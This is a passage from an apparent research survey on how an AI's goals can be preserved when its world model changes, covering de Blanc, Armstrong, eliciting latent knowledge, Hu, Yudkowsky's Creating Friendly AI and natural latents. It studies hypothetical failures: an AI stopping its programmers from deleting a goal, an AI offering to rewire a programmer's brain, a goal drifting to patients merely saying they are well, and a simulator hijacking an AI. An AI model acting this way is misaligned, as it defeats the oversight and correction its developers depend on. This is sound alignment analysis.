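The quantity that the procedure minimises does not include the utility function. The carer AI shows how much this matters. Suppose its only sensor is a microphone and its old model has two states, well and ill. The old model assumes that people accurately report whether they are well or ill. The AI then learns that these reports can be wrong, so its new model has four states, one for each combination of actual and reported health. For simplicity, suppose the only action is waiting, which changes nothing.

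| New state | Old state the designer would choose | Old state under the best-fitting map |
|---|---|---|
| Well, and says so | Well | Well |
| Ill, but says she is well | Ill | Well |
| Well, but says she is ill | Well | Ill |
| Ill, and says so | Ill | Ill |

The designer's map gives an infinite mismatch between the two models, because it sends a woman who is ill but says she is well to the old state "ill", where the old model gave that report zero probability. The map based on what she says gives a mismatch of 4 bits, the lowest possible, since two old states can't keep four new ones apart. Even if the old model had given misleading reports a probability of 1 in 100, the mismatch would be more than 17 bits for the designer's map and about 4 for the other. De Blanc's procedure therefore translates the carer AI's goal into having people say that they are well, which is a goal defined on the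 sensors, the kind he had rejected.

More sensors would help, because a sick woman who claims to be well may still leave her breakfast uneaten. But the procedure would weigh the uneaten breakfast against her claim by how much each helps prediction, and it would still not use the designer's reasons for caring about health.

In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader called the search for a specific algorithm premature, given how many hard philosophical problems are involved. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The choice matters in the carer example because it produces the infinite penalty, although a gentler measure would also favour the map that fits the microphone. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.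 He poses the quantum case but does not solve it.

An agent with a badly translated goal is unlikely to stop working. Even an agent that cares only about a speck of dust in a galaxy that probably doesn't exist has a reason to gather resources, in case the galaxy does exist. A nearly correct translation may be worse, because the agent's behaviour will look normal for longer.

### Finding the readings that a goal allows

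De Blanc also raises the possibility of giving utilities for only some of a model's states and having the agent generalise to the rest. Armstrong's version of that task is concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept across the kind of break he calls model splintering. Sometimes a concept has several possible successors in the new model, and sometimes it has only one real one. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong's example of a concept with one successor is energy, which is not quite the same thing before and after relativity but has a definite continuity.

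Armstrong's slides *"Generalised" models* set out a formalism for this. A model is a triple {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as temperature, each with its possible values. E is the set of environments the model covers, each described by its features, and Q assigns probabilities to them. A relation r links each old environment to the new ones that could correspond to it. For any set of environments S₀ in the old model and S₁ in the new one, the probabilities must satisfy

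Q₀(S₀) ≤ Q₁(r(S₀)) and Q₁(S₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(S₁))

In a refinement, one old environment splits into several new ones, and the two conditions together require the probabilities of the new environments to add up to the probability of the old one. Suppose an old model describes a tank by the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas in it, and a new model also specifies which gas it is. If the old model gave a full tank a probability of 0.3, the new model's probabilities for full tanks of helium, carbon dioxide and so on must add up to 0.3.

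Most changes of model, according to the slides, are refinements followed by improvements, in which the features stay the same and the probabilities get better. Here the improvement replaces the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. Suppose an AI must keep a one-litre tank full at 320 kelvin. Under the ideal gas law, one mole of any gas in that tank has a pressure of 26.3 atmospheres, so "holds one mole" and "is at 26.3 atmospheres" are the same condition. Under the van der Waals equation, a mole of helium is at about 26.9 atmospheres and a mole of carbon dioxide at about 23.8. Bringing the carbon dioxide up to 26.3 takes about 11 per cent more gas. A customer who pays for gas by the mole wants the tank to hold one mole, while an engineer who worries about it bursting wants it at 26.3 atmospheres, and the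 old model gives no basis for choosing between the two conditions.

Splitting the tanks by type of gas did not harm the goal. The better equation made the goal's two readings differ, and the slides list improvements among the things the formalism does not yet integrate. Armstrong also says he is unsure whether the formalism is useful except as a tool for thinking.

He has a second toy example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, that shows how many readings there can be. A factory sorts "rubes", which are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night, from "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs that glow. An AI gets a reward for each rube. It could count red things, smooth things, cubes or dark things, or use any weighted mixture of the four counts whose weights add up to 1. One such mixture is

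cube + 0.5 × smooth + 0.5 × dark − red

This mixture gives 1 for every rube and 0 for every blegg, even though it lowers the score for redness. It gives −0.5 for a furry red egg that does not glow, while a simple count of red things gives 1. Armstrong says that the reward has splintered when several simple ways to extend it disagree, or when no simple way exists. A system that checks for this can use the result to decide when to slow down. AIXI has no such check, since it treats a revolution in physics like any other data and reweights its programs.

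The check has to start from the original training situation each time, because a series of small steps can be ambiguous overall even when each step seems unambiguous. Suppose the AI at first notices only colour. After it leaves the factory, it goes on counting red things, and when it later learns about shape, "count red things" still looks like the obvious reading. If it instead compares the new model directly with the factory, it finds that the reward could equally have been for cubes.

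The system also needs to see cases where features that usually occur together don't. In an experiment described on AXRP, Armstrong's company worked with images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. The labelled images showed either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of any digit would also be enough to sort the images. Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled images the system sees later. A mixed pair, such as a zero above a one, shows that the top and bottom digits can differ. By the same reasoning, the carer AI can't list "health" and "words" as rival readings of its goal until it has met someone whose words are untrue.

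### Choosing among the candidates

Armstrong thinks finding the right candidate is one of the bigger challenges, perhaps bigger than choosing it. If an AI is deciding between making videos of happy people and making people happy, he says, most of the problem is solved, because someone can tell it which was meant. But he regards asking people as a stopgap for systems much less capable than we are, and expects that it ultimately won't work.

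His placeholder for a cautious choice is to combine the candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding up their logarithms. We can try this on the carer AI's hundred people, with the same effort per person and the same 100 units in total as before. If x people recover, at 5 units each, and y people say they are well, at 1 unit each, the AI maximises log x + log y subject to 5x + y = 100. The best plan spends half the effort on each, so 10 people recover and 50 say they are well. With the correct goal, the AI would have cured 20 people, and with the goal left behind by the rotation, it cured nobody. If getting someone to say they are well took half the effort, the AI would get twice as many people to say it and still cure 10.

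That protects against hard optimisation, but it depends on the list of candidates. If there are ten candidates and each needs separate effort, health gets a tenth of the budget and 2 people recover. If health is not on the list, nobody may recover.

The method also breaks down when candidates are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, imagined two readings of his wish for a high bank balance. Under one, he always wants it high, and under the other, he wants it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Past that length, nothing is good on both readings. Armstrong answers that human values seldom reverse for no reason, that people would reject such a reversal if asked, and that an extrapolation procedure should take this into account. He adds that a sudden loss of value and a sudden doubling are equally arbitrary, so the two cancel out. This is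 plausible, but it makes the method rely heavily on a prior over concepts. The designer has to supply that prior in advance, and at this point Armstrong has only a list of factors to include in it, such as simplicity and people's opinions about their own preferences.

### Translators trained on the cases people can check

A designer could also train a second system to do the translating. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed the best-known form of this task in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. The predictor's internal states may encode whether the diamond is really there, even when a thief has put a photograph in front of the camera. The second system, called a "reporter", uses those states to answer the question "Is the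 diamond in the vault?"

People can train the reporter only on cases in which they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two reporters give different answers when the cameras mislead people, which is when the owner most needs the translation. The carer AI has the same problem, but here the people who label the cases play the role of the microphone.

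There is also an argument that no method can guarantee a good translator from such data. Suppose we had a method that meets two conditions:

- its reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no"
- its reporter says "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people can judge.

Any new "yes" must be correct, so we can add that case to the training set and run the method again. If this keeps working, the set grows until it covers every case, including some where the question's meaning depends on what we want. The original data contained nothing about our values, so it is hard to see how the reporter could have learned them.

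If a robot surgeon turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would look sound, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. Moving the dog across the room or turning it around would do no harm, and neither would mirroring a diamond. A reporter has to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to tell that the mirrored dog is no longer healthy but the mirrored diamond is still a diamond.

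The argument doesn't prove that the rounds ever reach every case, and it assumes that someone can keep finding predictors whose internal states hold the answer in an accessible form. That assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the set grows to include questions with no clear meaning, so we may already have reason to doubt it. A less ambitious reporter could instead answer "ambiguous" to such questions. The planner would then choose only plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, and nobody would have to decide whether diamond dust counts. The objection is that knowing when to answer "ambiguous" also takes knowledge of our values, since someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to flag the dog.

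The cautious reporter seems good enough for diamonds, because many plans clearly leave the diamond in place. It helps less with a goal such as "she is well", because a capable AI will offer treatments nobody has seen before, and caution would rule out many of the good ones. A theorem about when two minds' concepts must correspond would partly solve this problem, and research on natural latents aims to find one.

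### Concepts that split, merge and change their names

The approaches so far take the old and new concepts as given and try to connect them. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, asks what makes concepts change. Examples include Pluto, which is no longer classed as a planet, and the morning and evening stars, which the ancient Greeks named separately and later recognised as one object, Venus.

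His account uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it also has y. Treat everything an agent has experienced as one long string, I. Two parts of it, P₁ and P₂, count as concepts if any one of the three strings can be recovered from the other two. The cost of the split is its excess information:

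Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

If a whole takes 1,700 bits to describe and each of its two parts takes 1,000, describing the parts separately takes 300 extra bits. Those bits are either information that both parts repeat or information added by the split. An astronomer who describes the morning star and the evening star separately describes much of the same orbit twice, so merging the two descriptions shortens the total.

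Boundaries move in a similar way. When a new piece of experience X arrives, Hu compares K(X | P₁) with K(X | P₂) and, ignoring the bits needed to describe the boundary, assigns X to the concept that allows the shorter description. K can't be computed exactly, so in practice he uses the best description found so far. For text, he can use a language model's probabilities and assign a passage to the group of passages that makes it easiest to predict. Hu points out that a piece can later move to the other concept if more computation yields a shorter description. A goal that refers to one of these concepts could therefore drift while the agent is thinking, even without new evidence about the world.

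The framework has a device for keeping a concept's identity, which Hu calls a ground. This is a small anchor, such as a few examples or a short specification, and the agent looks for the split whose parts are cheapest to describe given their grounds. If the grounds are G₁ and G₂, and P₁ and P₂ are the parts that the agent ends up with, one of his theorems states that, up to a small logarithmic term,

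K(G₁) + K(G₂) ≥ K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

The agent could always put all its experience into one part and leave the other empty. Describing that split takes a length of at most K(I), so the best split has a description no longer than K(I), given the grounds. Adding the length of the grounds gives an upper limit on the length of the parts.

This quantifies the worry about narrow data in value loading. A few examples can specify "cat" because cats are a natural division of experience and the excess is small. If human values group things in a way that compresses badly, with an excess of 10,000 bits, any learner, however clever, needs grounds of at least about 10,000 bits.

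Compression also favours shorter descriptions regardless of which distinctions matter. Suppose half the people in the carer AI's records are well, and their words match their health in 999 cases out of 1,000. Recording health and words separately takes about 2,000 bits per thousand people, while recording one and listing the exceptions takes about 1,011. Hu's splits lose no information, so the exceptions stay in the record, but compression still favours a single concept that covers both health and words. The designer's goal depends on the 11 bits that distinguish them.

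Hu also proposes a public server where people and AI systems could register concepts under fixed identifiers. Anyone could challenge an entry, and a better-scoring version would replace it. If an AI's goal cited an entry by its identifier, each successful challenge would change what the AI was working towards, unless the goal also carried its own ground and the AI checked every new version against it.

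## Creating Friendly AI: a goal that points at something outside the machine

De Blanc's procedure tries to preserve a goal that someone has already written correctly. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky suggested instead that an AI should have one top-level goal, Friendliness, and treat its current account of Friendliness as a hypothesis about a target outside the machine. The programmers know something about that target, so what they type is evidence about it. He calls this external reference semantics. When the AI's concepts change, it can go back to the evidence and work out again what the target is, so it doesn't have to translate its old definition into the new concepts.

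### One correction and four machines

Yudkowsky tells the same short story four times. A programmer instructs an AI to love its mommy and daddy, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and the programmer protests that he meant something else.

In the first telling, the AI's goal is correct by definition. The AI refuses to revise it, because a revised AI would make fewer copies. The same reasoning applies to any goal of this kind. Suppose an AI has goals G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers want to delete G3. The AI predicts that it will work towards all three goals if it stops them, but only two if it lets them go ahead. It judges both futures by its current goals, which include G3, so it stops the programmers.

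In the second version, the programmers have added a higher goal of keeping them satisfied with the goal system. The AI readily drops the copies and offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The third AI knows that its goals ought to come from what a sane programmer wants, and that people who change their minds have usually learned something. It accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth AI also has some experience of being wrong. It judges that a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake, so it asks first.

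The first and third AIs hear the same protest but respond differently because they describe their goals differently. Yudkowsky sets out three ways an AI could describe its goals.

| What the AI takes itself to be pursuing | What follows |
|---|---|
| Whatever the concept labelled "Friendliness" contains | It can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier |
| A fixed list: fulfil requests, respect people's choices and so on | It resists tampering, but also resists correction |
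| The outside thing that the list approximates | It accepts corrections and gains nothing by rewriting the list |

The carer AI with the rotated encoding belongs in the first row, since its goal was whatever the first unit happened to hold.

### How a typed sentence becomes evidence

The simplest version of the scheme uses Bayes' theorem. Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 possible worlds in which the AI is considering some action, X. In 90,000 of them X is Friendly, and the programmers approve in 72,000, wrongly object in 9 and stay silent in 17,991. In the remaining 10,000 X is unFriendly, and the programmers object in 9,000, wrongly approve in 100 and stay silent in 900. An AI that hears approval is in one of 72,100 worlds, and X is Friendly in 99.86 per cent of those. An objection lowers the probability that X is Friendly from 90 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Silence raises it from 90 per cent to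 95.24 per cent, because the programmers are more likely to comment when X is unFriendly.

The AI's doubt about its description of Friendliness also gives it a reason to stay correctable. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. In most decisions the doubt lowers every option's chance of success equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. It matters when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would then be less likely to resolve the doubt.

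Attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough to produce this behaviour. A system whose goals gain or lose weight when someone presses certain keys could use exactly the same arithmetic, but Yudkowsky expects it would end up caring about the keys. The AI also needs a model of why people press them.

This scheme offers some protection against the rotation because a goal hypothesis, unlike the carer AI's readout, predicts what the programmers will say. The old readout gives half the full score to a woman who is ill but says she is well. If the programmers object to that score, their objection is a prediction error, which learning can correct.

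The programmers' approval is a reliable guide only if they know when a patient is ill. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that its target is health and 10 per cent sure that its target is patients saying they are well. An ill woman says she is well, and the programmers believe her and approve. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers approve of 80 per cent of good outcomes and 1 per cent of bad ones, so their approval is 80 times as likely if the target is what patients say. The AI's confidence in health falls to about 10 per cent, and a second case of this kind lowers it to 0.14 per cent. The AI has followed the rules exactly, but two honest mistakes by the programmers have led it to pursue the wrong target. The 1 per cent may be right as an overall error rate, but it is far too low for cases in which the patient misleads the programmers, so the AI needs to know which kinds of cases its programmers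 get wrong as well as how often they make mistakes.

### The reasons behind a statement

The next part of the design has the AI consider what caused the programmers' statements. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, separately for each of thousands of vehicles, to get that vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. Then it encounters vehicle 4,145, for which it has no instruction. An AI that treats each instruction as an isolated fact has no target speed for this vehicle. If the AI instead models the source of the instructions, it can infer a general rule in the programmers' minds and so expect 40 for this vehicle too. If someone then types 39, it has some reason to suspect a mistake.

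A shaper is a source of goal content, or something that modifies another shaper. For example, most people would reject a proposal to give half weight to requests from anyone whose surname ends in "p", because they believe in moral equality, which is one shaper. That belief comes from a habit of demanding a reason before treating people differently, which in turn comes from the ordinary expectation that things have causes. An AI that has learned these shapers can answer questions its programmers never considered.

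The AI can also correct its programmers' mistakes. If a programmer calls something moral because of a sound shaper and a false belief, the AI can keep the shaper, replace the belief with the truth and draw the conclusion again. In the carer example, the programmers approved because they cared about health and wrongly believed the patient. An AI that understood this would count their approval as further evidence that the target is health, which reverses the calculation above. But it must first work out that they care about health and not about patients who sound contented. Their explanations and other decisions should help, but the AI then faces the original question again, this time about the programmers' reasons for approving.

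Shapers cause goals but are not goals themselves. The AI can't satisfy the shaper behind moral equality by making the world more symmetrical, just as it can't satisfy a programmer's good judgement by editing her brain. Yudkowsky intends this distinction to rule out the brain-rewiring in the second story.

Sometimes a programmer is sure that an action is wrong but can't fully explain why. An anchor marks her statement that it is wrong as a reference to whatever was going on in her mind when she decided. If she gives an argument against the action that turns out to be bad, the AI keeps some confidence in the prohibition and looks for the real reason, by questioning her or by using what it knows about people. An advanced AI could in theory scan her brain, since the anchor refers to a physical event. Yudkowsky warns against letting an anchor justify any line of reasoning that happens to reach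 the right conclusion. He also warns programmers against anchoring everything they are nervous about. The AI would correctly trace all those anchors to their nervousness, and if it had reason to think the nervousness was misplaced, it would discount all the anchors at once.

### When the process itself went wrong

Causal validity semantics applies the same kind of questioning to the AI's code and architecture. A typist who means to write "friendly" and finds "frq" on the screen deletes the q, because it wasn't part of the plan. Likewise, the AI should undo the effects of bugs in its code and of radiation that flips a bit in memory, because the programmers didn't intend them. Yudkowsky would begin teaching this with a typing error. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it and explains that her finger slipped, and the AI learns to separate what she typed from what she meant.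 Later lessons would cover false beliefs and bad reasoning. The programmers could tell the AI that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and ideally it would rewrite itself accordingly.

The underlying rule is that an effect can't be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky admits that this gives the chain of valid causes no starting point. Nothing on the early Earth was a valid source of goals, so something valid must at some point have had a cause that wasn't valid. He replies that if the rule invalidated every goal, there would be no reason left to apply it. He would therefore let the shapers judge one another and the AI's history, without requiring a foundation beneath them all. He says he is still "slightly shaky" on this.

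The AI's trust in its programmers is also circular, because its first reason to believe them is that they say they are reliable. Yudkowsky thinks this is harmless as long as they really are reliable, but it limits how confident they can make the AI by insisting. If the AI learns from other sources that there is a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers overstate everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. A deliberate lie about something basic could do much more harm, since the AI would have to suspect everything they said afterwards and possibly its own source code.

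Yudkowsky also concedes that external reference semantics would fail in a very capable AI if used alone. Once an AI can predict everything its programmers might say, hearing them say it adds almost no information. If the AI also has a flaw in the structure of its goal system, nothing the programmers say will fix it, because the AI treats their statements only as evidence about the goal's content. Causal validity semantics is meant to handle flaws of that kind, and Yudkowsky wants it in place while people can still change the AI from outside.

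The design constrains what can justify goal content and how the AI may revise it. It leaves almost everything else to learning, including which concepts the AI forms, how it encodes them and what Friendliness turns out to involve. A designer can therefore state the constraint before anyone knows what the AI will learn, without the structural description that a search for diamond requires. But the goal then depends on a few other concepts, chiefly "programmer", "cause" and "mistake", which can drift like any others.

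### Finding the right cause

An AI can look for a target by asking what causes certain data, as diamonds cause pictures of diamonds. To do this, it needs a world model with identifiable causes, such as a causal network. Even then, the picture on its webcam has many causes, including the lens, the lighting and perhaps a photograph somebody is holding up. A typed sentence has even more. Yudkowsky traces an AI's causal history back through its programmers' fingers, decisions and upbringing to the Big Bang, and includes the asteroids that didn't hit the Earth. The word "cause" doesn't specify which of these is the target. The lesson with the misspelt word shows the AI which cause its programmers have in mind, but the AI has then learned a category from examples, and later learning can move the category's boundary.

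"Programmer" has the same weakness. An AI might learn that programmers are the people who type at a particular keyboard. If those people later have a language model draft their messages, the AI must decide whether the messages still reflect what they know, and its training may never have distinguished messages they wrote themselves from messages drafted for them.

A stranger objection is that someone else might become the most likely cause of the AI's keystrokes. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky credits the general form of this problem to Paul Christiano. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs like ours, all receiving the same keystrokes. Suppose our AI believes that there are 999 simulated copies for each original and can't tell which it is. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, it will be 99.9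 per cent sure that its keystrokes come from the simulator. An AI that serves whoever causes its keystrokes would then serve the simulator.

The attack works through our AI's beliefs about what such a being would do, so the simulator sends no signal and may not even have to run the simulations. The argument is speculative, since the attack works only if the AI thinks about distant superintelligences in some detail, expects them to care what happens here, and expects them to choose as though their decisions could influence its predictions about them. Yudkowsky would prefer to keep most AIs from thinking about such beings at all, and he suggests that some safeguards should depend on a direct input, such as a switch. A simulator might change the AI's beliefs about who pressed the switch, but people here can still make the signal arrive. The argument still exposes a general weakness: a goal defined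 by the probable cause of some data can change completely when the AI's beliefs about that cause change.

### Asking the programmers

When a concept becomes unclear, the AI could ask its programmers what they meant. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a similar response for a young AI that finds people's wishes too unpredictable or contradictory to work out. The AI calls a programmer and leaves the problem pending rather than guess, or it suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way.

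The AI can ask its programmers what "carbon" means as long as its concept of "programmer" is still clear. But suppose it has learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms, and its new model of the world contains only quantum fields. Then it can no longer identify the programmers it needs to ask. It could ask someone else where they are, but it would first need to know whom to trust on that question. Each step relies on another concept that the same change to its model may have disrupted.

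Suspending itself or shutting down would end the regress, because neither requires the AI to find anyone. Both are safe, but an AI that stops whenever it learns new physics won't be much use. It might do better to ask early, while the old model still works and it can still find the people it means to ask. But all these policies require the AI to notice that something has become unclear, and the carer AI had no doubts after its encoding rotated.

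### What a battery gauge needs

Ordinary instruments also have to stay connected to distant things, and a laptop's battery gauge shows how much machinery this takes. A reading of 84 per cent means that certain pixels are lit, that a display program received the number 84, that a chip in the battery calculated 84, and that the battery is about 84 per cent full. Each meaning relies on more machinery than the one before and is easier to break. If the chip goes wrong, the pixels will still match the number the display program received, but the laptop may shut down unexpectedly.

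The chip estimates the charge from measurements of current, the times of those measurements and a reference point from the last full charge, because no sensor reads the charge directly. Suppose a battery holds 5,000 milliamp-hours and the chip's current readings are 10 milliamps too low. After 100 hours of use, its total is wrong by 1,000 milliamp-hours, so a gauge that reads 84 per cent should read 64. The next full charge resets the estimate to a known point. As the battery ages, it may come to hold only 4,000 milliamp-hours, and the chip then also has to correct what it counts as full.

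This kind of work is called reference maintenance, and it keeps a local signal tied to a distant thing while conditions change. A typed "You have been Friendly" needs it too. The link between that message and the patient's health depends on the security of the programmers' accounts, their honesty, their knowledge of the patient and the AI's concept of a programmer. Any of these can fail while the others still work. Somebody would have to examine a sample of patients directly, confirm through a second channel who is typing, and test after each round of training whether the AI's concept of a programmer still picks out the same people.

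These checks must also be independent of the thing they check. The full charge can correct the gauge because the chip detects it without relying on the running total. Programmers who rely on what patients say have no such independent check. Error correction preserves whatever referent the checks define, even a wrong one, so their corrections would keep the goal tied to the patients' words.

### What Yudkowsky kept

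Yudkowsky abandoned the 2001 design but kept some of its aims. In 2004, he wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right on the first try, "not even close". He still approved of having started by asking what happens if the programmers get the goal wrong. He also still wanted a goal that people could keep correcting as the AI rewrote itself.

His new proposal pointed the AI at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. If a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, he would want box B if he knew more. This is close to keeping a shaper and correcting a false belief. The procedure for working out what people would want is also provisional, and may rewrite or replace itself if they would want that. The 2004 paper leaves out the technical side of building such an AI, so it doesn't explain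 how a machine would preserve the meaning of "people" or "want" while its concepts changed.

On his homepage, Yudkowsky tells visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and says, "I do not share his opinions." In the online discussion *How much of Eliezer’s 2001 FAI document is still advocated*, a commenter called the design chapter mostly premature, nontechnical speculation, though perhaps a step towards something more rigorous. That seems fair, because the 2001 text explains valid causes mainly through examples such as the misspelt word, and an AI would need a definition to find its programmers again after its world model changes.

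## Natural latents: when two minds' concepts are bound to translate

Yudkowsky's 2001 design pointed the AI at something outside the machine, but some of what people value exists only in their own picture of the world. Suppose a man wants the ghosts of his ancestors to be happy, and would not settle for merely believing that they are. An AI that tries to help him will find no ghosts. The example comes from *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argues that human values are a function of latent variables. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity included in a model to explain observations. Trees, other people's moods and the positions of atoms are all latent, because the eye receives only light.

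If an AI that serves such values plans with the man's world model, it will predict badly wherever he is wrong about the world. If it plans with its own model, that model may not contain the things his values are about.

Questioning people does not solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a woman pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is happening in a remote country. Usually the pictures show no sign of it, and she ranks the world as highly as the others, but when they include a news photograph of a mass grave, she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news. It could ask her to rank its actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects, and she would have no concepts for some of the actions, just as a medieval farmer had none for genetic engineering. Observing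 her behaviour does not solve the problem either, because she may care about the happiness of people whom none of her choices will ever affect.

Most concepts, unlike "ghost", refer to something real. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn about one tree by looking at another. Wentworth thinks even an alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern. He wants a way to tell which latent variables correspond to something another mind could find, and what they correspond to.

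Abram Demski, in a 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, makes the ghosts matter more. He imagines a society in which people justify honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by appeal to the wishes of ancestral ghosts. Someone there who learns that there are no ghosts could react in at least three ways:

- keep the values and drop the ghosts from the explanation
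- drop every value that rested on the ghosts, which leaves physical pleasure, beauty and dancing
- go through the values one by one, keeping those she would have come to anyway and discarding those that the belief in ghosts had warped.

A good enough model of her might predict which of these she would do. Demski argues that she might not trust her own reaction, and would want help thinking it through before anyone treated it as her real values. A formula like de Blanc's would settle the matter by goodness of fit alone.

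Demski also doubts that translation is the right aim. A good translation may not exist, and he would then want the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the best one available. People also already trust experts whose concepts they don't share, as when a patient believes that an outstanding psychiatrist can judge how depressed she is better than she can, though she doesn't understand the psychiatrist's theory. Demski would therefore have the AI plan with models that, according to people's own beliefs, track what they care about. This seems right as a standard, but it requires people to judge whether a model far beyond their understanding is tracking the right thing. In later work, Wentworth looks for a narrower class of concepts for which a translation is certain to exist.

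### Two models that make the same predictions

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures. The carer AI before and after its rotation is a mild example, since a simple map connects the two encodings. Quine's argument does not guarantee that such a map exists in general. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) observe that in practice people translate between each other's concepts surprisingly well. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they heard it.

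The setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of space or two periods of time. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values, but each explains the observables with their own latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. The problem is to find when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

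The answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, meaning that anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate between X₁ and X₂ in this way, because a model doesn't fully explain X₁ and X₂ if they still depend on each other once its latent is known.

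A latent is *redundant* if each observable is enough, alone, to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame shows the frame's colour, so the colour is redundant across patches. Real cases meet this condition only approximately, so the working version requires H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each observable Xᵢ, where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits still needed to specify Λ once Xᵢ is known.

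A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one region from those of the other, because the molecules' chaotic motion has scrambled everything else the regions might have had in common.

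### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case with two observables has a short proof. Given any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If each were a fair coin toss, for example, they would disagree half the time. So Λ′ has just one possible value for each value of Λ.

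When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the number of bits of dependence between the observables that Λ leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the redundancy error.

Alice's guarantee follows. If her latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so his latent determines hers. This holds for any Bob who makes the same predictions and whose latent fully explains the link between X₁ and X₂.

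No condition weaker than redundancy would guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob might use X₁ as his latent variable, which is legitimate because X₁ can't vary with X₂ once X₁ is fixed. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well, and that is the redundancy condition. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* explained that the theorem must also assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which translates into every model but carries no information.

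If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two latents can differ only in their labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell use a coin example to check how large the errors are. Carol does not know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

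The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The median is nearly redundant, because the batches will have the same median unless the bias is very close to a half. Their medians differ about 1.8 per cent of the time, and the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch fixes its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. This is fairly close to the value from a direct calculation, about 0.04 bits.

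The median is still a poor natural latent because it fails the other condition. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. This table compares the median with two finer descriptions of the coin, using approximate figures that are not in the paper.

| Latent | Redundancy error | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the first batch | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
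| Share of heads in the first batch, sorted into ten equal bands | 0.4 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Exact bias | Unlimited, since no number of flips fixes it | None |

Finer bands leave less of what the batches have in common unexplained, but the batches then fall into different bands more often. A concept that is only approximately natural is a compromise between these two errors, and a person and an AI could settle on different compromises.

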